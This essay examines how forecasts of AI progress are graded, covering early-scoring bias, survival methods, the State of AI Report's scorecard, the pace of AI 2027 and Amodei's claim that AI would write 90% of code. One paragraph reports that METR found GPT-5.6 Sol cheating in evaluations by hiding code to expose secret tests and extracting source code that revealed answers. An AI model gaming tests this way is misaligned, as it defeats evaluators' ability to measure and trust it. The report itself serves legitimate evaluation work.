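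The tournament had asked about 2024 instead, so Steinhardt used Metaculus's newer forecasts as a stand-in for the outcome. A calibrated group's 95th percentile should have a 5% chance of being too low. Metaculus gave the superforecasters' 95th percentiles a 25% chance of being too low on MATH and 50% on MMLU, compared with 15% and 30% for the experts. Both groups looked overconfident, the superforecasters more so. Steinhardt had previously thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts were worse than other forecasters. The experts may have thought more carefully when making formal forecasts for a small reward, and those who volunteered may also have been better informed than most.

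Forecasters have also overestimated some outcomes. The AI Digest survey's median forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and public concern were too high. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, published in 2021, found weak and inconclusive evidence that the site's users had expected more progress than occurred. Prieto found no bias in an earlier set of 34 questions answered by top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts.

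There is much more evidence that AI forecasts have been too low for capabilities than for adoption or public opinion. Forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low more often than too high, and the low ones have usually missed by more. Superforecasters have tended to miss by the most. Raising every AI forecast to correct for past caution would have improved the 2025 revenue forecast but worsened the one for public concern.

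### What a fair set of questions needs

A fair test of forecasters starts with a list of everything they might reasonably have to predict, drawn up before anyone writes a question. The list could include every benchmark on which at least three leading companies reported results last year, and organisers could then draw benchmarks from it at random. If they instead choose the benchmarks people are talking about, they will tend to pick those on which scores have just started to rise. They also need to decide how much weight to give to each of benchmarks, revenue, adoption and laws.

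The choice of thresholds also affects which forecasters look good. If a survey asks only whether AI will score above 90%, cautious people look good in a slow year. If it asks only about 50%, bold people look good in almost any year. Asking for a full probability distribution avoids this problem. With yes-or-no questions, organisers can set several thresholds for each quantity. They can also word some questions so that fast progress means "no", which helps to distinguish people who expect fast progress from people who just tend to say "yes".

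The questions that have resolved so far may also be unrepresentative of the full set. Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench's resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons and questions drawn from datasets. In the 2022 tournament, the first 38 questions to resolve were mostly those with the nearest deadlines, and different forecasters might do better on the questions about 2030. Graders should report how many questions remain open and what kind they are.

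Organisers should publish their baselines with the questions, including each baseline's formula, starting value and period of past data. One no-change baseline and two trend baselines would be enough for most benchmarks. If the AI Digest organisers had done this for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, readers could have seen in advance that "the trend continues" meant anything from 57% to 96%.

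## What goes wrong when forecasts are scored before their deadline

Grading forecasts too early can give misleading results even when the set of questions is fair. A question such as "Will an AI system do this by December?" can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. A grader who looks only at resolved questions in the summer will therefore find that every event happened.

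Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 50% chance of happening during the year. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and the events happen at a constant rate, so one that is still outstanding in June is as likely to happen in the next week as it was in the first week of January. After a fraction *s* of the year, the chance that a given event has happened is

1 − 0.5ˢ.

| End of | Happened | Failed | Still open | Share of resolved questions that happened |
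|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 16 | 0 | 84 | 100% |
| June | 29 | 0 | 71 | 100% |
| September | 41 | 0 | 59 | 100% |
| December | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

In June, 29 of the 50% forecasts have resolved and all 29 events have happened, so the grader concludes that the forecaster is far too cautious. In December, once the rest have resolved, the full set of 50% forecasts looks perfectly calibrated.

Early grading also favours whoever gave the highest probabilities. The next table adds two badly calibrated forecasters, one who gave all 100 events an 80% chance and one who gave them all 20%.

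| Probability given to every event | Brier score in June, resolved questions only | Brier score in December, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The bold forecaster and the cautious one score equally badly over the whole year, but in June the bold one has an almost perfect score, far better than the calibrated forecaster's.

Forecasting sites that keep a running record can have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a site opens 100 of these one-year questions in January and another 100 in July, then counts its resolved questions at the end of December. All the January questions have resolved, half of them "yes". Only 29 of the July questions have resolved, all "yes". The record shows 79 "yes" resolutions out of 129, so events the site gave a 50% chance seem to happen 61% of the time.

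The direction of the bias depends on the question's wording. "Will this company still have the top model in December?" can resolve "no" in March but not "yes", so early grading makes forecasters look too confident that things will last. Questions about a fixed event, such as the Mathematical Olympiad, usually resolve on the same day whether the answer is "yes" or "no" and don't have this problem.

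Early outcomes are informative if the grader compares them with what the forecaster expected by that date. In the example, a calibrated forecaster expects 29 events by the end of June and will usually see between 20 and 38, so 45 would be good evidence that the forecaster was too cautious. Cotra's ten predictions implied five successes by the end of 2026 but, at constant rates, only about four by mid-August, when *Hurtling through 2026* checked them. A constant rate is often a poor assumption for AI. If benchmark scores climb steadily towards their thresholds, they are very unlikely to cross in the first few months, so even a handful of early crossings would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low.

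### Records that can only rise

Many AI forecasts predict a running maximum, such as the best score any model has achieved on a benchmark by a certain date. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong many months before the deadline, as soon as a model beats it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline, because a new model might still reach it.

The same applies to credible intervals. About one outcome in ten should fall above a calibrated forecaster's central 80% intervals, and about one in ten below. In the summer, a grader can find only the outcomes that fall above. An interval that contains the current record can't be counted as a success yet, because the record may still rise above it.

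Epoch AI judged the forecasts in the 2025 AI Digest survey after the year had ended. The median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 88%, which was too high, since the actual best was 80.9%. A grader in October 2025 could already have counted a forecast as too low if the best score had passed it, but could not have counted the median as too high, because a new model might still have reached 88% by December.

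The rules of Manifold's market on METR's 50% time horizon create this asymmetry. The market lists thresholds from 6 to 50 hours, and any threshold that a model passes can resolve early. A result of 12 hours would settle the questions about 6, 8 and 10 hours, while the one about 40 hours would stay open until the end of the year. Early grading would make the traders look good here, because they had given those three thresholds chances of 98%, 95% and 92%. Early grading makes forecasters look too cautious only if they gave the early events middling or low probabilities.

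Forecasts are sometimes judged wrong even though they haven't failed. When METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, Planned Obsolescence announced that Cotra's forecast for the end of the year had been too low, although the new record was still below the bottom of her range of about 15 to 40 hours. The judgement was about the pace of progress, since the previous model had come out only two and a half months earlier. It may well have been sound, but a grader couldn't have scored it. METR's 95% confidence interval for that single measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which included Cotra's whole range.

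Measurement error also tends to push records up. If five models can all really manage ten-hour tasks, and a tester's estimates have independent errors of about 30%, the highest of the five estimates will typically be 13 or 14 hours. A forecaster who said ten would look too cautious despite being right about every model. (The effect is smaller for METR, because its models attempt the same tasks and so share some of the error.)

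A published record can fall if the tester revises it. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical adjustment that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A 20% cut would reduce an 11-hour record to 8.8 hours. A market that had already paid out on the record reaching 10 hours would then have done so on the basis of a figure later revised below that threshold.

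### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025 and made forecasts that he calls formal, "if rushed". On 24 October 2026 he published a scorecard of five of them.

| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Latest outcome he gives | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | 32% | 94% (September 2026) | End of 2026 |
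| LiveCodeBench Pro, best score | 23% | 53% (end of 2025) | End of 2026 |
| METR 80% time horizon | 6 hours, range about 5 to 9 | Past 3 hours (April 2026) | End of 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (July 2026) | End of 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | An interval that contained the outcome | 5.7% (end of 2025) | End of 2025 |

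LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems. Todd counted three forecasts as within his intervals and two as misses, both much too low. He concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress.

The two forecasts that missed would still have missed if they had been scored in December. The best FrontierMath score had already passed the forecast of 32% by the end of 2025, a year before the deadline, and then rose to 94%. Early scoring can reveal such a miss sooner, but it can't create a gap of 62 percentage points. The best LiveCodeBench Pro score was also more than twice Todd's forecast a year before the deadline.

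Todd's count of three hits is less secure, because only the forecast about work tasks had reached its deadline. He described the METR forecast as on track, but METR's published record for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 hours and 6 minutes, was well below the bottom of his range. Revenue was the only forecast he thought might prove too optimistic. If OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all the revenue he had in mind, it would have to more than double between July and December to reach his median, although a smaller increase would still fall within his interval. If both outcomes are below his intervals at the end of the year, the final count will be one hit, two forecasts that were much too low and two that were too high. Fewer of Todd's intervals would then have contained the outcome than he reported, but his errors would no longer all be in the same direction.

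Todd's wider conclusion depends more on other people's forecasts, and on a comparison with *AI 2027* and the predictions of company leaders. He forecast higher scores on the two benchmarks than most panel members did, so most of them missed by even more. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Most people expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. All these forecasts were too low, and events after October could not change that.

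In October, nobody can yet tell how many of the other forecasts will turn out too high. The panel's surveys also cover robotics, the economic effects of AI and security. If its members expect too much of robots by the end of 2027, nobody can show it until that year is over, whereas a robot that beat their forecasts would make news at once. A scorecard written before the deadline will therefore tend to overrepresent forecasts that were too low. Todd does mention that caution has been right so far about the economy, since he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

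Todd's most striking example comes from mathematics. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by December 2027, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up. One such surprise is a poor basis for judging a forecaster, because a calibrated forecaster who gives 7% to each of 30 milestones should expect about two of them to happen, and people will write about those two long before the deadlines for the other 28 have passed. The researchers' median still looks about 28 years too late, on a question where many of them had relevant expertise.

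### The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon

METR's record of 3 hours and 6 minutes came out before the panel's spring 2026 survey had closed, but it passed only the public's year-end median of 3 hours. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, 18 minutes above the record, and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours, 24 minutes above it. Todd wrote in October that most people had expected 3 hours and that models had already got there, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, only the public's median was that low.

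Part of the sudden rise came from a delay in reporting. Todd says the 3-hour mark was passed in April, but METR didn't add the result to its page until 8 May. METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks and that publication can come much later. The 1.5-hour starting figure that the institute gave respondents on 20 April may therefore already have been out of date for the best model, and some of the apparent three weeks of progress had probably happened before the survey began.

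The record then stopped rising. In August, Claude Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to METR's page, which listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. In November, Naam still described METR's 80% chart as ending with Mythos Preview. Kinniment and colleagues assessed public models again that month, and any longer horizon that the institute accepts from their work would raise the record. If none counts by 31 December, the experts' and superforecasters' medians will be slightly too high, and the public's will be the most accurate of the three, at 6 minutes too low.

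Such a result does not show that AI progress stalled in May, because METR has limited capacity, warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models, and has had trouble measuring some of the newer ones. In June METR (2026) tried to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave away the answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

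Todd, by contrast, used an index of Anthropic's models to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam reports this estimate but argues that such extrapolations greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Even if the true figure were much smaller, though, the panel's medians would be far too low. A forecaster can therefore be almost exactly right about METR's published record while being badly wrong about the models. Someone who graded the forecasts early, using only the May result, would have noticed neither possibility.

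### Forecasts of dates

The institute also asked when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of 8 hours. The median superforecaster gave an even chance of this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

If METR measures 8 hours in 2027, all three medians will immediately look too late. But nobody can say that the superforecasters' median was too early until 2028 has ended without such a result, or that the public's was too early until the end of 2037. Someone who collects date forecasts to score will find mostly events that happened sooner than expected, unless they also include forecasts whose predicted dates passed without the event.

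A median date also leaves out most of what a grader needs. If an event arrives two years before a forecaster's median, the forecaster may have given an arrival that early a 40% chance or a 2% chance. For its question about artificial general intelligence, the institute published more of the distribution. Given that the panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Those three points are enough for a rough score, and a grader can use them to check in 2039 whether the forecast is on course.

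The two METR questions also show why the shape of the distribution over time matters. Going from 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at the end of 2028 takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every 20 months. The superforecasters' medians for 2026 implied about the same number of doublings in just over eight months. Separate medians needn't reflect any one person's view, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. A grader who assumed a constant chance per month would misread such forecasts, because a steadily rising record has almost no chance of reaching 8 hours at first but is much more likely to reach it later.

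### How to grade fairly

The safest remedy is to wait for the deadline. Graders who score earlier can report a forecast as too low once the record has passed it, but they should withhold the overall count until the deadline passes, because only then can they tell which forecasts were too high.

When questions have different deadlines, graders should group them by when they opened and score each group together. A site could publish its results for all one-year questions opened in 2025 at the start of 2027, when the last of them has reached its deadline. Grouping by resolution date would mix these questions with ones opened in 2026 that resolved "yes" early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel's monthly surveys as a source of precise, falsifiable forecasts. The panel is well suited to grouping by opening date because each survey already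 forms a group.

If the forecaster has given a probability for every date, a grader can produce a fair score much earlier by replacing "Will it happen by December?" with "Will it happen by June?", which resolves for every event at the end of June. At a constant rate, 80% for the year implies 55% by June, 50% implies 29%, and 20% implies 11%. With these probabilities, the June scores in the earlier example are as follows.

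| Probability for the year | Implied probability by June | Brier score in June, all 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 0.275 |
| 50% | 29% | 0.207 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.242 |

The calibrated forecaster now scores best in June as well as in December. A grader can repeat this for every date up to the present and add up the scores. The sum is the continuous ranked probability score applied to time and cut off at today's date. It remains proper because every question it includes has an answer, whether or not the event has happened.

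Statisticians who study survival face the same difficulty when a medical trial ends with some patients still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, but they do know that each has survived so far, and they include that fact. For an open forecasting question, the corresponding log score is

−ln(probability that the event would not have happened yet).

In the example, the forecaster who gave 80% for the year implied a 45% chance that any given event would not have happened by June, so each question still open then adds 0.80 to their penalty, compared with 0.35 for the calibrated forecaster. For an event that has happened, the grader uses the probability the forecaster gave to the week or month in which it happened.

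Survival methods can also correct the running record of the site that opened 100 questions in January and 100 in July. Of the 200 questions, 58 resolved "yes" in their first six months, leaving 71% without a "yes". Only the January questions have reached their second six months. Of the 71 still open at the start of that period, 21 resolved "yes", leaving 70.4% without one. Multiplying the two shares (0.71 × 0.704) gives an estimate that about 50% of questions get through both periods without a "yes". Events that the site gave a 50% chance therefore happen about half the time, rather than 61% of the time, as the resolved questions suggested.

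This calculation, known as the Kaplan–Meier method, assumes that the July questions resemble the January ones. That assumption could easily fail for AI, where organisers write harder questions as the old ones become too easy. The method also doesn't correct for shared causes. If one model release in November settles 20 questions, survival methods count 20 events, and the grader still has to treat them as closer to one.

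### The same problem in tests of AI forecasters

To avoid waiting a year for each result, researchers who build AI forecasters often use backtests. They give a model only the information available at some past date, then ask it about events whose outcomes are already known. Choosing questions that have resolved introduces the same selection bias as grading early, and a model that knows the date of the test can exploit that bias.

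*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows how scoring a question before its deadline can reveal the answer, using a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a test in 2025 already has the answer, it must be "no", and the model can work that out without knowing anything about her health. Similarly, if a test in 2024 already has the answer to whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, it must be "yes", because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036.

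That question comes from a dataset that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024, whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early, so a model didn't need to forecast them. In another dataset, of questions that had resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. Even these small shares can matter when comparing nearly equal models. A model that answers all the trivial questions correctly and with certainty gets a Brier score of zero on at least a tenth of the second dataset, while one that forecasts from what people knew at the time may do badly on them.

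Writing questions afterwards from news reports causes a related bias, because newspapers cover what happened far more than what didn't. If a company closes early in 2025, few later articles mention it, so the test is unlikely to include a question about its third-quarter revenue, even though someone could reasonably have asked it in 2024 and the correct answer was zero. In one such dataset, even weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy by picking up signs of this bias. Researchers have tried adding altered versions of the questions with the opposite answer, but many of these are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

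*Pitfalls* recommends using only questions for which the tester could already have confirmed every possible answer. This rule reduces the number of questions, which are already scarce. By the same standard, only one of the five forecasts in Todd's scorecard was ready to score in October 2026.

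## Grading predictions that state no probability

If a forecaster never said how likely an event was, a grader can't judge their calibration even after the deadline passes. "AI will pass this exam by December" could come from someone who is 55% sure or 95% sure. Suppose a commentator makes ten such predictions and six come true. The commentator was calibrated if they were about 60% sure of each, overconfident if they were 90% sure, and too cautious if they were 40% sure.

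Hardly anyone who publishes ten predictions expects all ten to come true, but a grader who takes them literally treats each one as a claim of certainty. The Brier score is then just the share of predictions that failed, and a single failure makes the log score infinite. Stating a probability avoids this problem. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects dozens of public statements, including one that gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.36. Taylor can mark most of the others only as true, false or somewhere in between.

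### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

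Whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how likely the predicted events were. The table shows what 33 hits would mean if a well-informed outsider had assigned a probability to each prediction when it was made.

| Outsider's average probability | Hits the outsider would expect | What 33 hits would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | The authors knew much that the outsider didn't |
| 48% | 33 | The authors did no better than the outsider |
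| 70% | 48 | The authors chose badly |

The authors argue that a coin toss is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. They are right about the coin toss, but they published no estimate of how unusual the events were. DeepLearning.AI's review of the 2025 edition, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, however, said that year's predictions "mostly seem like matters of course". Its example was the prediction that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, which turned out to be wrong.

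The predictions also vary a lot in difficulty. In 2019 the authors predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the leader drove 1.45 million. In 2021 they predicted that the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion, and a year later it was worth about $165 billion. The two count equally in the total, although the first was much safer.

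A higher hit rate may therefore just reflect safer predictions. The AI critic Gary Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, or 94%. He mostly predicted limits on AI, such as unreliable agents and few profitable companies. If "high confidence" meant about 95%, a calibrated forecaster would expect about 16 of 17 to be correct. Marcus's higher hit rate doesn't show that he forecasts better than State of AI does.

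### Partial credit and self-grading

Five of the ten predictions from 2025 were partial hits, compared with eight of the previous 59, so whether the 2025 set scores better or worse than earlier ones depends on how much credit a partial hit gets.

| Value of a partial hit | 2018–2024 (59 predictions) | 2025 (10 predictions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 20% |
| Half a hit | 59% | 45% |
| A full hit | 66% | 70% |

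The authors award a partial hit when a prediction was right in direction but failed a specific condition. Several of the 2025 predictions combined two events. One was that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump issued an order against such laws in December 2025, but the authors found no such Supreme Court ruling, so they gave the prediction half credit.

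Half credit makes such combinations much safer than they look. If two independent events have probabilities *a* and *b*, and one event without the other earns half a point, the expected credit is

*ab* + ½[*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)] = (*a* + *b*)/2.

For example, if the order had a 90% chance and the ruling a 2% chance, the full prediction had a 1.8% chance of coming true, but its expected credit was 0.46 points. An author can therefore add a dramatic and very unlikely second half to a safe prediction and still expect nearly half a point.

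The scorecard in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* gives a reason for every grade, so readers can check them, and some grades are generous. In 2021 the authors predicted that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. They scored this a hit because Google's MaxViT "almost matched" the record, with 89.53% against 90.88%. MaxViT also had about a fifth of the record-holder's parameters, not a tenth. By the authors' own definition, approaching a threshold without crossing it should earn only a partial hit.

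Another hit depends on a change of wording. The authors say they never edit a prediction after publishing it, but according to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 edition took a prediction that an AI company would acquire a chip company and broadened "acquires" to "acquires or builds". They also gave half credit to a prediction that a media company would face an investigation over the 2024 US election, explaining, "Not yet, but there's still time."

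The authors were less generous with a 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate, giving it only half credit because they weren't sure how to evaluate it. Reducing the ImageNet and chip grades to partial hits would lower the overall record only from 48% to 45%, or from 57% to 56% if partial hits earn half credit. The treatment of the 13 partial hits matters more, since counting them all as full hits would raise the record to 67%.

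The authors also compare their scores by subject. For predictions made up to 2024, they scored 75% on industry and 38% on both geopolitics and investment, and concluded that they were better at predicting technology companies than dealmakers and governments. But geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, and the authors scored 67% on policy, which also depends on governments. Their industry predictions may also have been easier.

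They attribute many misses to timing. In 2023, for instance, they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. This happened, but later. A hit rate counts that prediction the same as one that never comes true. If they had given a probability for each of several dates, a grader could have credited them for expecting the event and penalized them for expecting it too soon.

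### Measuring the pace of a scenario

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes many quantities changing together from April 2025 onwards. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast these quantities are changing in reality compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means that progress is on schedule. If a quantity takes twelve months to reach a level that it reached in six months in the scenario, its pace is 0.5.

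The project's main finding was that quantitative progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The project grouped 15 predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Without the grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

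The project had a good reason to use categories, since seven measures of computing power tend to rise and fall together. But the choice matters to anyone who uses the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the time since April 2025 gives these dates for the same transition:

| Pace | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
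| 58% | Spring 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The project itself expects slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves its 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The result for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which forecast the grader uses. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error and rose too fast. Since readers in 2025 had only the published curve, 0.66 is the fairer grade for the public forecast, but 1.04 is more useful for deciding whether to trust the underlying model.

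A wrong starting value can distort the pace too. The project's measure of "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI software research, had a pace of only 17%. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI's effects, cited this as a sign that the most important part of the forecast was far behind. Two of the scenario's creators, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, replied that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Uplift had risen about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level. Suppose a scenario predicts that the speed-up will grow from 30% to 50% in a year, and it actually grows from 10% to 30%. The increase matches the prediction, but the pace is zero because the speed-up has only just reached the scenario's starting value.

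Some measures also change suddenly. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, rather than in June as in the scenario, and Lifland put the pace of valuations at 44% in the first grading. A few months later, he wrote that valuations were about on trend.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found a pace of 70–90%, with about 75% as its working figure. This time it removed predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, so the rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. One of the removed predictions, a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, had been among the project's worst misses, since the best actual score was 74.5%. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is progressing now, but a record of the scenario's accuracy should keep them.

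Pace also can't be measured for an event that doesn't happen. In the scenario, the Chinese government has consolidated the country's AI efforts by mid-2026. The project saw no sign of this and called the scenario's mid-2026 section "more of a miss". It grades such events in words and leaves them out of the percentage.

### The most likely path and the median

Todd points out that *AI 2027* showed the path its creators thought most likely (a modal forecast), and that this path was faster than their median forecast. A pace below 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they expected too much.

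The most likely year for an event can be earlier than the median year because the event can't happen in the past but can be delayed for decades. Suppose someone gives an AI milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, which makes it the natural year for a story, but the median is 2029. A calibrated forecaster who sets the story in 2027 should therefore expect to look too early 75% of the time.

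At the 65% pace, after adjusting for slower growth, the transition would begin in mid-2028. When the project published its first grading, two of the scenario's creators had later medians for full coding automation. Kokotajlo's was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The world could therefore be well behind the scenario and still ahead of both medians. To test the two men's calibration, a grader would need to use the probability distributions they published rather than the story.

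### Amodei and 90% of the code

While discussing programming jobs at an event in Washington on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said we were not far from a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The Council on Foreign Relations published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

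He gave no probability for either claim. Elsewhere in the talk he mentioned "70 or 80 percent confidence", but that was about AI matching Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. He also didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the claim as 90% of "all the code produced", which is a natural reading, since he was answering a question about employment in general. He may have meant only code at Anthropic. A grader would then still have to decide whether to count only the code that engineers merge into the company's shared codebase or also scripts they run once and discard.

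The six months ended in September 2025. That month, The Information judged that the prediction hadn't come true, taking it to cover all code. Its estimates came from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which gave the prediction an F and put AI's share at about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that reaches production. Taylor called the prediction "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure.

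Amodei disagreed, saying in October that the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it works with, according to Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI*. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he replied that it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company, and perhaps close to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including one-off scripts.

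Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, company leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code. In October 2026, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes, the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes.

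| Reading of "the code" | Autumn 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | About 40% by Claude's estimate | No overall figure (Google reported 75% of its own code) |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Over 80% in May, over 90% of contributions in September |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Perhaps close to 90% | 90% or more, according to its leaders |

Thubron, who gives the figure for Google in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, warns that companies count different things. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that the head of Anthropic's coding product said AI wrote all of his code, but one person's share is little evidence of a company's average.

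Amodei's prediction was wrong on the two readings most listeners would have had in mind, but it may have been about right on the reading most favourable to him. If the filing used a similar measure, the share for merged code at Anthropic probably passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after he spoke. He correctly predicted the direction and an enormous change that many people doubted, but the change took two to six times as long as he said.

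### A rule fitted afterwards

Todd says that someone who had assumed that what AI company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would "have done pretty well". Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code barely fits that range, and only if he meant code at Anthropic. If he meant all code, the 18 months ended in September 2026, and AI probably wasn't writing 90% of the world's code by then, since even Google had reported only 75% earlier that year.

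The fit isn't evidence for the rule, because Todd proposed it in October 2026, when he could already see how long such claims had taken. Anyone can find a range that covers the delays they know about. Suppose a grader collects the delays of several past claims and uses the shortest and longest as the range. Every past claim fits by construction. If the next delay is similar to the earlier ones, the chance that it falls inside the range is

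(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of past claims. That is 67% for five claims and 82% for ten. Even this assumes that the grader included claims that haven't come true yet, whose delays are still growing. Taylor's collection includes Elon Musk's statement in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, which Taylor marked "mostly false". A rule based only on claims that eventually came true would leave such statements out.

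How people collect claims can also reverse the conclusion. Taylor found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, while Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated it. Taylor explains that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress. Todd relied more on surveys, which also include people who would never have volunteered a prediction.

Todd's rule is still worth testing. A grader could list every six-month claim that leaders of the main AI companies make in the first half of 2027, specify what each one means, and count how many come true between six and 18 months later. Claims that come true early or not at all would count against the rule.

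### Turning words into probabilities

Researchers have tried to recover probabilities from forecasts that state none. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues took 237 predictions from 14 documents about international politics. Readers estimated the probability that each document implied for its predictions, setting aside their own views as far as they could. Separate raters, who hadn't seen the documents, decided what had happened. The researchers averaged the readers' estimates, which they could then score like any other probability forecasts.

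The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.7, though one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%. For the 187 predictions that the raters could resolve, the inferred probabilities differed from perfect calibration by an average of 11 percentage points. However, the readers saw 11 of the 14 documents years after publication, so they might already have known some outcomes. A single word can be even less clear than a whole document. Lehner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people's interpretations of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%.

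The main objection is that the grader ends up supplying the forecast. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested for this using 99 predictions based on intelligence reports. Experienced analysts gave their own probability for each event, then read the report and gave the probability it implied. Compared with the other readers' average, their reading leaned towards their own view 61% of the time, when it should have been 50% if their views had no influence. The researchers call this a small effect, but the readers were professionals explicitly told to consider only the text. A commentator who already has an opinion of Amodei may well be less careful.

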